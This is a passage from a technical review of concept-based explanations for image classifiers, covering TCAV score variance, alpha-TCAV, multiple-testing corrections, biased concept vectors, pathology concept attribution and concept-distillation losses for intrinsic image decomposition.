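One could also test a method on known spurious features, such as the jerseys that accompany basketballs. Suppose the method placed the known feature among its top 50 concepts for 36 of 40 classes. This would be far better than chance, since a random 50 would include the feature only 10% of the time even if the list had only 500 concepts. But the test would not assess the other 49 concepts, and a scientist looking for a new sign would not know which of the 50 to pick and would have to investigate them all.

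U-ACE's error estimates also leave out CLIP's own errors, because the method treats CLIP's scores as correct. CLIP may not have learned a specialist term such as "cribriform growth". If its scores for the term are noise, U-ACE will give the concept a weight near zero, even if the network relies on it. If the scores consistently track another feature that the network represents, U-ACE may report that feature under the wrong name. Both problems can also affect other methods. *CE-FAM* (2025), which presents another method based on models like CLIP, warns that irrelevant concepts in the list may rank highest. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found a concept bottleneck model that gave "white throat" as the explanation for its prediction on a bird with a black throat.

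The formula for $V$ also caps a weight's variance at $\lambda/\epsilon_k^2$, and this cap is lower for noisier concepts. A concept absent from the probe images can therefore receive a weight near zero with a narrow error bar, even though the images provide no evidence about its importance. A user should check $\alpha_k$ and look for images that contain the concept before concluding that a network ignores it.

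### A thousand concepts for tissue slides

Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, come closer to the situation of a scientist with a long list of concepts. They collected 989 terms for visible features of tissue from the captions of educational pathology videos, and used the same list to explain classifiers for seven tasks in six organs, such as telling two kinds of lung cancer apart. Pathologists already know how these cancers differ, so the study tests whether the explanations recover known differences.

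One language model turned the top concepts for each type of cancer into a short description, and a second compared that description with pathologists' curated reference. The F1 score combines the share of the description that the reference supports with the share of the reference that the description covers. The second model's scores correlated at 0.87 with a pathologist's.

| How concepts received their scores | Average F1 |
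|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.09 |
| Similarity to each small tile of the slide, all 989 concepts | 0.11 |
| The same, keeping the 25 highest per tile | 0.31 |
| Sparse decomposition of each tile | 0.47 |
| Sparse decomposition of the whole slide | 0.50 |

With plain similarity scores, the long list did no better than guessing. To find out why, Lazard and colleagues used kidney images that showed one of 200 concepts. On average, 83 of the 989 concepts scored noticeably higher on these images than on images without the concept. Images of clear cytoplasm raised the scores for "clear cell", a closely related concept, but also for "corps ronds", a very different one.

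Sparse decomposition works like dictionary learning with a fixed dictionary of named concepts, so a concept gets no weight if others already account for what it would contribute. This cut the average number of concepts from 83 to 1.9. But it also made the right concept harder to detect, lowering its average AUC from 0.73 to 0.58.

Lazard and colleagues didn't test U-ACE, but their results point to a weakness in it. If two terms have nearly identical CLIP vectors, as "clear nucleus" and "corps rond" did in their study, they will have nearly the same activations and errors. U-ACE's penalty will then split the weight about equally between them, so the wrong term will look about as important as the right one.

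The choice of CLIP model also mattered. Three pathology models all supported accurate classifiers, but the average F1 was 0.50 with one and only 0.27 and 0.22 with the others, so a scientist can't judge the concept scores by the classifier's accuracy. Lengthening the list to 3,346 terms brought no clear improvement. Adding the reference terms missing from the list raised F1 by 5 points, but a scientist who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which terms are missing.

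The explanations also depended on the patients. When Lazard and colleagues applied the same trained models to slides from a second collection, F1 stayed about the same for one kind of lung cancer and rose for the other. It fell from 0.52 to 0.31 for a subtype of breast cancer and from 0.43 to 0.27 for a subtype of colorectal cancer. The second collection had far fewer slides for these two subtypes, so some features may have been rare or absent, as ice rinks may have been in PASCAL.

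### Limiting the number of false concepts

Under certain assumptions, statistical tests can guarantee a limit on how many of the reported concepts are false, which U-ACE and sparse decomposition do not. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) test whether a model's output is statistically independent of a concept, and whether it is independent once the other concepts are known. For example, "stick" might be related to the output for "dog" because dogs often carry sticks, but add no information once "tail" and "paws" are known.

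Their procedure resembles a series of bets that the network's output depends on the concept. The bettor starts with 1 unit and stakes part of it on each new batch of data. If the output is independent of the concept, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence of dependence, and concepts for which this happens sooner rank higher. The tests apply directly to the original network, without the linear models used in U-ACE and concept bottlenecks.

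Testing 1,000 irrelevant concepts at the 5% level would still produce about 50 false positives. Teneggi and Sulam therefore also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false concepts among those reported. At a rate of 10%, a report of 20 concepts should contain about two false ones on average. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) also controls this rate, using knockoffs, the fake copies of features described above for sparse autoencoders.

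These guarantees have limits. The conditional test needs a good model of how the concepts occur together, and Teneggi and Sulam designed it for about 20 concepts chosen by the user. A "true" discovery also means only that the network depends on the concept's score in the images tested. If CLIP's scores for "corps ronds" actually follow clear cytoplasm, the test may correctly find that the network depends on those scores, but the concept's name will still be wrong.

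A scientist with hundreds of hypotheses can start more simply by adding decoys, which are concepts known to be irrelevant. For a kidney classifier, a tenth of the list could be terms that apply only to other organs. If the other irrelevant terms behave like the decoys, each decoy among the top 50 suggests about nine more false concepts there. Repeating the analysis with other images and a second CLIP model would rule out more candidates.

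Whatever remains is still a candidate finding. Lazard and colleagues published 34 descriptions for 26 molecular tasks whose links to tissue appearance are mostly unknown. The description for head and neck cancers caused by the human papillomavirus includes dense groups of immune cells, which agrees with other studies, but also a pattern typical of a skin cancer. Lazard and colleagues propose that experts grade such features in new patients and test the grades against the label. Because the features have standard names, pathologists could start grading without the training that the tumour-adipose feature required.

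## Why repeated TCAV tests can disagree

The TCAV score can change between runs even when the network, the concept and the concept images stay the same. Each run trains the CAV against a new random sample of other images, which gives a different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a concept might score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. The first score would suggest that the concept supports the class, and the second that it has no consistent effect.

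They measure how much a CAV varies by adding up the variances of all its entries. They prove that this total eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images, assuming, among other things, that the CAV approaches a limiting direction. Using ten times as many images should therefore cut the total variance to a tenth.

To test this, they computed CAVs for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They trained 50 CAVs at each sample size $N$ from 10 to 300 and fitted the curve $a/N+b$ to the variation. The table shows the values of the fitted curves at one layer.

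| Type of CAV | Variation, 10 random images | Variation, 300 random images | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

A pure $1/N$ decline would be 30-fold. The difference of means, which subtracts the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images, comes fairly close. The support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV software, doesn't, perhaps because its training adds more randomness. Collecting more random images therefore helps much more with some types of CAV than with others.

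### When more random images don't help

The TCAV score may not converge even if the CAV does. For a single image, the sensitivity score $S$ is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance also falls as $1/N$. Let $\mu$ be the value $S$ would have with unlimited random images, and let $\sigma^2/N$ be the variance of $S$. TCAV uses only the sign of $S$.

In the last layer before the output, every image has the same gradient, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. If $\mu=0$, $S$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the variance of the TCAV score is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$, the largest possible for a score between 0 and 1. Using 10,000 random images instead of 100 brings $S$ ten times closer to zero, but its sign is still equally likely to be positive or negative, so the variance of the TCAV score remains $\tfrac14$.

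If $\mu$ isn't zero, more images do help. With normally distributed noise, the chance of a positive sign is $\Phi(\sqrt N\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For $\sigma=1$:

| Random images | Chance of a score of 1, $\mu=0$ | Variance, $\mu=0$ | Chance of a score of 1, $\mu=0.1$ | Variance, $\mu=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 0.25 | 69% | 0.21 |
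| 100 | 50% | 0.25 | 84% | 0.13 |
| 400 | 50% | 0.25 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 1,600 | 50% | 0.25 | over 99.9% | below 0.001 |

In most classes the gradients differ, and only some images, which Wenkmann and Garreau call borderline, have a true sensitivity near zero. If 20 out of 100 images are borderline and share a gradient, the signs of their sensitivities flip together and move the TCAV score by 0.2, which gives a variance of $0.2^2\cdot\tfrac14=0.01$ at any sample size. If the signs flipped independently, the variance would be only 0.0005, but independence is unlikely because one CAV determines all the signs.

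This floor was low for the three patterns in the ResNet-50. With logistic regression at the same layer, the fitted variance of the TCAV score levelled off at 0.0013, a standard deviation of about 0.04. For a small network that predicts people's income from census data, with CAVs from support vector machines, the variance levelled off at 0.05 to 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.31. A single score of 0.7 from this network would therefore mean very little.

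### Averaging the scores or smoothing the sign

Averaging TCAV scores over several CAVs reduces this disagreement. If the $s$ runs are independent, averaging divides the variance by $s$. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend splitting a fixed supply of random images into several runs of modest size. For users who need the direction itself, for example to steer a network, they instead recommend computing one difference of means from as many random images as possible.

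In the other remedy, an image with a sensitivity score near zero casts half a vote instead of a whole one. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the hard sign with the smooth function $\Phi(\alpha S)$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, every image counts as one half, and as it grows without limit, the ordinary TCAV score returns. For a class of $m$ images, they adjust $\alpha$ to the noise in each one:

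$$\mathrm{TCAV}^{(\kappa)}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Phi\Big(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\Big).$$

Here $S_i$ is the sensitivity score of image $i$, $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of that score over repeated CAVs, and $\alpha=\kappa/\tau_i$. An image with a gradient of zero counts as one half.

For a difference of means, the user can estimate $\tau_i$ without repeating anything. Multiply the activations of every concept image and every random image by the gradient of image $i$, entry by entry, and add up the products. This gives one number per image. If these numbers have variance $v_1$ among $n_1$ random images and $v_2$ among $n_2$ concept images, then

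$$\tau_i^2=\frac{v_1}{n_1}+\frac{v_2}{n_2}.$$

The ratio $S_i/\tau_i$ is then the statistic of an ordinary two-sample t-test.

Schnoor and colleagues recommend two settings. With $\kappa=1$, each term is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive, given the data and no prior preference for any value. With $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same mean as an average over $s$ batches and no larger variance. An image with $S_i/\tau_i=0.5$ counts as 1 in ordinary TCAV, 0.69 under the first setting, and 0.60 under the second with five batches.

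They argue against splitting the images because each batch then yields a noisier CAV, which pulls the average TCAV score towards 0.5. The table shows this effect for 400 images, $\sigma=1$ and a class with a single gradient.

| Method | Mean, $\mu=0$ | Variance, $\mu=0$ | Mean, $\mu=0.1$ | Variance, $\mu=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CAV, hard sign | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.98 | 0.022 |
| Average over 5 CAVs, 80 images each | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.81 | 0.030 |
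| α-TCAV, $\kappa=1$ | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.92 | 0.017 |
| α-TCAV, $\kappa=1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.81 | 0.015 |

Splitting helps a lot when the concept has no effect. When the concept has an effect, splitting moves the mean from 0.98 to 0.81 and slightly raises the variance. Smoothing one CAV with $\kappa=1/2$ gives the same means as splitting and a lower variance in both cases. With $\kappa=1$, the variance is higher than with splitting if the concept has no effect, and lower if it has one. But with either value of $\kappa$, the variance at $\mu=0$ stays the same however many images there are, because $\tau_i$ shrinks as fast as $S_i$.

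The argument matters most when images are scarce. Random images are usually easy to get, so a user can add runs without making each one smaller. Concept images can be harder to get. Wenkmann and Garreau reuse the same ones in every run, but Schnoor and colleagues' version of averaging splits the concept images as well as the random ones, so five batches from 50 labelled haemorrhages would have only 10 each.

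Standard repetition of a TCAV test also does not capture the noise from the choice of concept images. By the formula for $\tau_i^2$, with $v_1=v_2$ and 50 concept images, going from 50 random images to infinitely many only halves the variance. The other half comes from the concept images, which TCAV normally keeps fixed. Repeated runs can therefore agree closely even though another set of 50 haemorrhage images would have given a different score.

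Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten classes and three training runs of the network. They used 40, 160 or 400 images per CAV, drew new sets of images 250 times, and compared α-TCAV with ordinary TCAV and with an average over five batches. Scores varied the most with ordinary TCAV and the least with α-TCAV at $\kappa=1/2$. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so smoothing mainly affects how confident the scores appear.

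Neither setting measures how much a concept matters. When $\kappa=1$, the score reflects the evidence for the sign of the sensitivity rather than its size, so a tiny positive sensitivity gets a score near 1 with enough images.

### Significance tests and how many to expect by chance

Kim and colleagues' significance test has a similar limitation. It compares the average of the repeated scores, $\bar T$, with 0.5. If the scores have standard deviation $d$ over $s$ runs, the statistic is

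$$t=\frac{\bar T-0.5}{d/\sqrt s}.$$

With an average of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.2, $t$ is 1.3 after 20 runs, which is not significant, but 6.7 after 500 runs, which is highly significant, even though the concept and its modest effect are the same. Since the user chooses the number of runs, almost any concept will pass with enough of them unless its long-run average is exactly 0.5.

Meaningless concepts can have an average TCAV score below 0.5, because TCAV counts a sensitivity score of zero as not positive, even if the CAV is reversed. If a fifth of the images have a gradient of zero, meaningless directions will average 0.4, and comparing them with 0.5 could make a meaningless concept appear to count against the class. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) instead compares each concept with random CAVs at the same layer, made from random images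 in place of concept images.

Researchers can also use random CAVs for a test that doesn't depend on the number of runs. A researcher builds, say, 999 fake concepts, each from as many random images as the real concept has, and scores them in the same way. If 4 of them score at least as far from the fake average as the real concept does, the p-value is $(4+1)/(999+1)=0.005$. Adding more fake concepts makes this p-value more precise but doesn't make it shrink towards zero.

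Most studies test more than one concept. Testing 40 concepts at 5 layers takes 200 tests. If none of the concepts matters, a threshold of 0.05 gives $200\cdot0.05=10$ expected false positives. If the tests were also independent, the chance of getting no false positives would be $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.004%. A scientist who publishes the ten best results could therefore be publishing only false positives.

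The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests, each p-value must be no larger than $0.05/200=0.00025$, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. A p-value this small requires at least 3,999 of the fake concepts described above for each layer, but all real concepts with the same number of images can share them.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the false discovery rate instead. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its position times 0.00025, and accepts every result up to and including that one. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.0007, and all the others exceed 0.05. The thresholds for the first three positions are 0.00025, 0.0005 and 0.00075, so all three pass, whereas Bonferroni accepts only the first.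 The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

Results for one concept at neighbouring layers will often be similar because the activations are related. The expected number of false positives is still 10, but they will tend to cluster. A concept that is significant at layers 3 and 4 has therefore not passed two independent tests.

### A stable score for the wrong feature

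Schnoor and colleagues' bird experiment also showed an error that using more images did not remove. They compared the scores with two reference CAVs. One compared all the birds with an attribute to all those without it. The other made this comparison within each species and then averaged over the species, so that it would be less likely to capture a species in which the attribute was common instead of the attribute itself. The two references often disagreed considerably. The gap between their directions remained as more images reduced the noise, and the error of some smoothed scores, measured against the species-balanced reference, even rose slightly.

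Suppose that the model in Yeh and colleagues' example of black and white cats and dogs depends only on colour, and outputs 1 for white fur and 0 for black. If 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black, its average output is 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for dogs, a difference of 0.8. But the causal concept effect (CaCE) of species is zero, because changing a white cat into a white dog leaves the output at 1. More photographs with the same mix of colours would make the estimate of 0.8 more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to zero.

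The same thing can happen to a CAV. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is $+1$ for white fur and $-1$ for black, and the second is $+1$ for a cat and $-1$ for a dog. The cats have average activations of $(0.8,1)$ and the dogs of $(-0.8,-1)$, so the difference of means is $(1.6,2)$. Scaling it to length 1 gives the CAV $(0.62,0.78)$. The output depends only on colour and rises by 1 when the first activation rises by 2, so its gradient is $(0.5,0)$ and every image has a sensitivity score of 0.31. The TCAV score for "cat" is therefore 1 in practically every run. Averaging over runs doesn't change it, and any significance test will find it significant.

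If the photographs contain equal numbers of black and white animals of each species, the colour averages out and the CAV becomes $(0,1)$, with a sensitivity score of zero. But a network that uses only colour may not represent the species. In that case, a classifier trained on the balanced photographs would do no better than chance, and the user would notice the problem. A classifier trained on the original photographs would be 90% accurate by using colour.

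CaCE avoids this problem only if nothing but the species changes. A generator trained on the same photographs might turn a white cat into a black dog, because most dogs in those photographs are black. The measured effect would then still include the effect of colour.

### Probes that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a classifier can detect a concept without having seen it. They used a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden, and proceeded as follows for each:

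1. Train an ordinary linear classifier, or probe, on the activations of 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. Run this probe on other images without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing it.
3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without the object.
4. Test both probes on 100 new images with the object and 100 without it.

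The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average. The second probes, whose training images did not show the object, were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two CAVs for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often share a room, had a similarity of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy is unreliable evidence that its CAV represents the intended concept. This seems right, but the similarity of 0.62 probably overstates how much of an ordinary CAV is background. The first probe selected the false positives, so they already lie in the direction of its CAV. The second CAV would therefore partly point that way even if the first represented the object perfectly. Some false positives may also share real features with the object, as a donkey does with a horse. To measure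 how much similarity the selection creates, experimenters could repeat the procedure with a concept whose direction they had built into the network.

Their pictures are more direct evidence. The CAV for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the CAV for "building" often responded to the upper corners of an image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. A "car" CAV trained to match outlines of the object instead responded more to shiny metal. More training images only slightly improved the TCAV scores for most types of CAV, as one would expect if bias is the main problem.

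### Layers, related concepts and position

Two teams can also get different results because they chose different layers. Nicolson examines this and two other properties of CAVs in the thesis and in *Explaining Explainability*, a paper written with three colleagues.

The first property is inconsistency across layers. Adding a CAV at one layer changes the activations at the next, and Nicolson finds that no single vector at the next layer has the same effect for all images. For example, if an activation is 2 for one image and −3 for another, and the next layer replaces negative values with zero, then a CAV that adds 2 to the activation raises the next layer's value from 2 to 4 for the first image but leaves it at 0 for the second. No single vector added at the next layer can do both. So "striped" can have different TCAV scores at two layers without an error in either.

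Nicolson measured the mismatch for stripes in a ResNet-50, using the best vector an optimiser could find as a lower bound and random directions as a rough upper bound. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues saw the mismatch affect test results. At the layer they mainly used, moving activations along the CAV for "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes. At several late layers, dog breeds didn't stand out. Since probes usually become more accurate in later layers, a user who chooses the layer by accuracy could end up with one of these.

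The second property is entanglement, in which the CAVs of different concepts overlap. Nicolson demonstrated it with three versions of Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple shapes, in which red and triangles appeared together increasingly often. The experimenter controls how often they appear together, and so can compare the similarity between the two CAVs with a known association, which is seldom possible with photographs.

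Third, a CAV can depend on position. Many layers keep separate activations for each part of the image, so a CAV can give stripes on the left more weight than stripes on the right. Nicolson trained CAVs on images with the concept in only one area and found that the weights reflected this position. In medicine, a set of lesion images taken mostly from left eyes could have a similar effect. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest adding up each type of activation over all positions before training the CAV. With this change, different types of CAV gave more similar TCAV scores, and the scores for unrelated classes moved closer to 50%.

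Nicolson also studied how the three properties affect a melanoma classifier, in part by comparing CAVs trained against random images with CAVs trained against skin images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. The choice matters because a direction that separates a pigment pattern from random images may mostly represent skin.

### Checks before reporting a TCAV result

Anyone who wants to present a TCAV score as a candidate finding can do the following:

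- **Plan the tests in advance.** List every concept and layer before computing any scores, correct for all of them, and report the layers where the concept failed.
- **Redraw the concept images too.** Compute the CAV from different subsets of the concept images as well as different random images, and give the average score, its standard deviation and the number of runs. If there are too few concept images to split, α-TCAV can use all of them at once.
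- **Choose negative images that differ only in the concept.** For a haemorrhage, these would be photographs from the same cameras and of eyes with similar other lesions, but without a haemorrhage. Fake concepts for the significance test should come from the same source as the real one.
- **Test the CAV on difficult cases.** Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose measuring accuracy on such cases, overlap with the outlined concept, and robustness to changes in the image. A CAV for "car" should give a low score to an empty road and a high one to a car indoors.
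- **Look at related concepts and positions.** Nicolson recommends checking whether CAVs for related concepts overlap as expected and mapping where in the image a CAV puts its weight.
- **Train the network again.** Schnoor and colleagues repeated their experiment with three training runs. If a concept matters in only one of several equally accurate networks, a scientist has little reason to look for it in patients.

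## Separating surface colour from lighting: prior knowledge as a training loss

The sensitivity scores behind TCAV can also serve as a training target. If a network depends on something it should ignore, a researcher can add a term to its training objective that penalises this dependence. Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023) call this term a concept loss in *Concept Distillation*. They tried it on biased classifiers and on separating a photograph into surface colour and lighting, a problem that nobody can solve without prior knowledge.

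### One photograph, infinitely many decompositions

Intrinsic image decomposition treats an image $I$ as the product of two others. The reflectance $R$ (also called albedo) is the colour of each surface, and the shading $S$ is the light that falls on it. At every pixel $p$,

$$I(p)=R(p)\,S(p).$$

A pixel with a brightness of 0.2 could show light paper in shadow ($0.8\times0.25$) or dark paper in bright light ($0.25\times0.8$). More generally, multiplying the reflectance by any positive pattern $q(p)$ and dividing the shading by the same pattern gives exactly the same photograph, so the pixels alone can't determine the reflectance or the shading. The most basic prior knowledge is that changing the lighting doesn't change an object's reflectance, and repainting the object doesn't change its shading.

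The ambiguity also makes results hard to score. A network that predicts a reflectance twice as bright as the reference and a shading half as bright reproduces the photograph equally well, but its pixel errors will be large. Reference decompositions of real scenes are scarce, so researchers mostly use rendered images or scattered human judgements.

### Lighting and surface colour as concepts

In *Interpreting Intrinsic Image Decomposition using Concept Activations*, Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2022) had already used CAVs to evaluate decomposition networks. They rendered standard 3D shapes on a white table. For the concept of changing surface colour, they kept the camera and light fixed and gave the objects 100 different colours or textures. For changing lighting, they kept the objects fixed and moved the light in steps of 2° to either side, which gave 44 images. They trained each CAV to separate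 one of these image sets from random photographs.

A decomposition network has no class score, so they used the error of each output instead. Let $R_{\text{light}}$ be the share of test images in which a small step along the lighting CAV reduces the error of the predicted reflectance, and let $S_{\text{light}}$ be the same share for the shading. $R_{\text{colour}}$ and $S_{\text{colour}}$ are the shares for the surface-colour CAV. The Concept Sensitivity Metrics are the ratios

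$$\mathrm{CSM}_R=\frac{S_{\text{light}}}{R_{\text{light}}},\qquad \mathrm{CSM}_S=\frac{R_{\text{colour}}}{S_{\text{colour}}}.$$

A high $\mathrm{CSM}_R$ is meant to show that lighting affects the shading more than it affects the reflectance. For the network CGIID and single textured objects, the shares were 0.605 for shading and 0.448 for reflectance, which gives a ratio $\mathrm{CSM}_R$ of 1.35. In the supplement, Gupta and colleagues explain that only the ratios are informative, because some networks had high shares for both outputs.

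| Network | Trained on | $\mathrm{CSM}_R$ | $\mathrm{CSM}_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGIID | Rendered scenes with known answers, human annotations | 1.54 | 0.91 |
| IIWW | Time-lapse videos | 0.88 | 1.52 |
| USI3D | Images without matching decompositions | 0.55 | 2.14 |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that CGIID did best with lighting because its training data include changes of lighting but rarely show the same scene in different colours. This is plausible and agrees with their example pictures, in which CGIID left the fewest shadows in the reflectance.

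However, the CAVs may not represent what their names suggest. A single image can't show that the lighting changes. The 44 images all show a rendered object on a white table, and random photographs don't, so the "lighting" CAV could largely represent that difference. Comparing images lit from the left with images of the same objects lit from the right would have isolated the lighting much better.

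The shares also measure insensitivity poorly. If every step along the lighting CAV made the reflectance worse, $R_{\text{light}}$ would be zero and $\mathrm{CSM}_R$ would be infinite, even though the reflectance depended on that direction in every image.

### Turning the score into a loss

The concept loss in *Concept Distillation* starts from the angle between a CAV $v$ and the gradient of the network's ordinary loss $L_o$ at the activations $f_l(x)$:

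$$L_C(x)=\big|\cos\big(\nabla L_o(f_l(x)),\,v\big)\big| .$$

To make a trained network less sensitive to the concept, Gupta and colleagues train it for a few more rounds on $L_o+\lambda L_C$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This pushes the gradient towards a right angle with the CAV. To make the network more sensitive, they would replace $L_C$ with $1-L_C$. The absolute value in $L_C$ prevents the training from overshooting and creating the opposite bias, but it also means $1-L_C$ doesn't specify whether the concept should count for or against a class.

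The cosine ignores the length of the gradient. With the CAV $(0.8,0.6)$, a gradient of $(2,1)$ has a sensitivity score of 2.2 and a concept loss of 0.98. A gradient of $(60,-76)$ has a slightly higher sensitivity score, 2.4, but a concept loss of only 0.02. A network could therefore reduce the loss by becoming more sensitive to other things rather than less sensitive to the concept.

Gupta and colleagues also wanted to compute the loss at an intermediate layer without going through the final output. For this they needed a target for the activations, and training data don't contain one. They therefore use prototypes, which are typical activations of each class. They group the activations of a class into $K$ clusters with centres $P_1,\dots,P_K$, and replace $L_o$ in the concept loss with

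$$L_p(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\lVert f_l(x)-P_k\rVert^2 .$$

The gradient of $L_p$ is $2(f_l(x)-\bar P)$, where $\bar P$ is the average of the centres. The concept loss is therefore small if the images of a class don't vary along the CAV, but two classes can still lie far apart along it. If every 0 is red and every 1 is green, a network could in principle minimise this loss and still tell the digits apart by colour.

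### Borrowing the concept from a teacher

A biased network is a bad place to learn a CAV. If it has only ever seen red zeros, its direction for "red" may partly mean "zero". Gupta and colleagues therefore learn the CAV with the help of a teacher, the network DINO, which was trained on a large number of images without labels. The biased network is the student. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the prototypes of each class from the student's activations.
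2. Run the concept images and their negatives through both networks, and train a small autoencoder whose encoder converts the teacher's activations into the student's.
3. Train the CAV on the converted activations, and keep it only if its classifier is more than 70% accurate.
4. Train the student on the ordinary loss plus the concept loss.
5. At regular intervals, move the prototypes part of the way towards the current cluster centres. If desired, repeat steps 2 and 3 to get a new CAV for the changed student.

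In a test with coloured digits, the teacher's CAV for "red" matched red patches better than red zeros, while the biased student's CAV matched red zeros better. But all of the student's similarities were within 0.03 of zero, so they are weak evidence that it confused the two.

The conversion in step 2 has to be imperfect. If it reproduced the student's activations exactly, the CAV would be the same as one computed from the student alone, with the same confusion. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that larger converters matched the student more closely but led to worse final results. The converter therefore has to align the two networks without reproducing the student's bias, and the paper offers no way to find such a converter except trial and error.

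### Coloured digits and faces

Gupta and colleagues first tested the method on four datasets in which an irrelevant feature predicts the label during training. In ColorMNIST, each handwritten digit has its own colour, and the test images invert the colours. In DecoyMNIST, grey patches at the edge of the image reveal the digit, and in TextureMNIST, textures do. In BFFHQ, the training images show the faces of young women and old men, and the test images show those of old women and young men. The table gives the test accuracy, for which guessing would give about 10% on digits and 50% on faces.

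| Dataset | Untreated network | Best earlier method tested | Concept loss, no teacher | Concept loss, teacher | Teacher and pixel-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.1 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 41.8 | 50.9 |
| DecoyMNIST | 52.8 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| TextureMNIST | 11.2 | 11.4 | 38.7 | 48.8 | 56.6 |
| BFFHQ | 56.9 | 61.3 | 59.4 | 63.0 | – |

The last column shows results when an older penalty on the influence of single pixels is added. The gains on coloured and textured digits are large, but the networks still misclassify almost half the digits. On BFFHQ, the advantage over the best earlier method is smaller than that method's reported variation between runs.

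In ablations, Gupta and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time and found that both the teacher and the prototypes help. On ColorMNIST, accuracy was 10.0% with neither, 27.0% with prototypes alone, 30.9% with the teacher alone and 41.8% with both, all without the pixel-level loss. Keeping the prototypes fixed during training lowered the 41.8% only slightly, to 40.0%. One of their tables gives 50.9% for the combination because it includes the pixel-level loss.

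They also replaced DINO with small teachers trained on digits. When 5% of the teacher's coloured training images had the biased colours, the student reached 40.5%, nearly as much as with DINO. At 90%, it reached 23.2%, which is worse than having no teacher. A teacher trained only on grey digits had no bias but also no examples of colour to learn from, and the student reached 23.6%. The teacher therefore needs training images in which the concept isn't tied to the label, but it doesn't have to be large. However, anyone who has mostly unbiased coloured digits could train the student on them directly.

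### Does the reflectance get better?

For the decomposition experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained CGIID further with the concept loss, either on the reflectance output alone or on both outputs. They used the same kinds of rendered concept images as in 2022. Since extra training might help by itself, they also trained a version for additional rounds without the concept loss. They tested all versions on ARAP, a collection of realistic rendered scenes.

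| Version | Error, reflectance | Error, shading | $\mathrm{CSM}_R$, rendered concept images | $\mathrm{CSM}_R$, real concept images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CGIID | 0.066 | 0.027 | 1.79 | 5.43 |
| Extra training only | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 3.42 |
| Concept loss, reflectance only | 0.052 | 0.027 | 1.89 | 4.89 |
| Concept loss, both outputs | 0.059 | 0.028 | 6.04 | 78.46 |

The reflectance error fell by 21% in the best version, while extra training alone raised it by 21%. This is the paper's best evidence that a concept loss can add useful knowledge to a model that isn't a classifier, but it is still fairly weak. The squared error can fall because the whole reflectance became brighter or darker, and structural similarity hardly improved, from 0.536 to 0.540. Gupta and colleagues don't report how much these numbers vary between training runs.

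They put more emphasis on the CSM scores, which improved dramatically when they trained both outputs. But the concept loss trains the network on nearly the same quantity, so we should expect the scores to improve. The score of 78.46 also requires a tiny denominator. Since $S_{\text{light}}$ can't exceed 1, $R_{\text{light}}$ must have been at most 1.3% for at least one set of lighting images. As explained above, this could mean that steps along the CAV almost always made the reflectance worse. The scores also don't track accuracy, since the version with the lowest reflectance error scored lower on real concept images than the original network did.

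A more direct test would show the network the same scene under two lights and measure how much the predicted reflectance changes. *Discontinuous Prior-Mode Sections and the Geometry of Ambiguity in Intrinsic Image Decomposition* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It alters the colour temperature, brightness and saturation of the light in rendered indoor scenes and records how far each pixel's predicted reflectance shifts. Across 1,998 images, the shift caused by colour temperature best predicted the network's errors. This fits the 2022 supplement, in which Gupta and colleagues found that all three networks confused the lamp's colour temperature with surface colour.

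The same comparison could also replace the concept loss. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ show one scene under two lights and $\hat R$ is the predicted reflectance, a training term of

$$\lVert\hat R(x_1)-\hat R(x_2)\rVert^2$$

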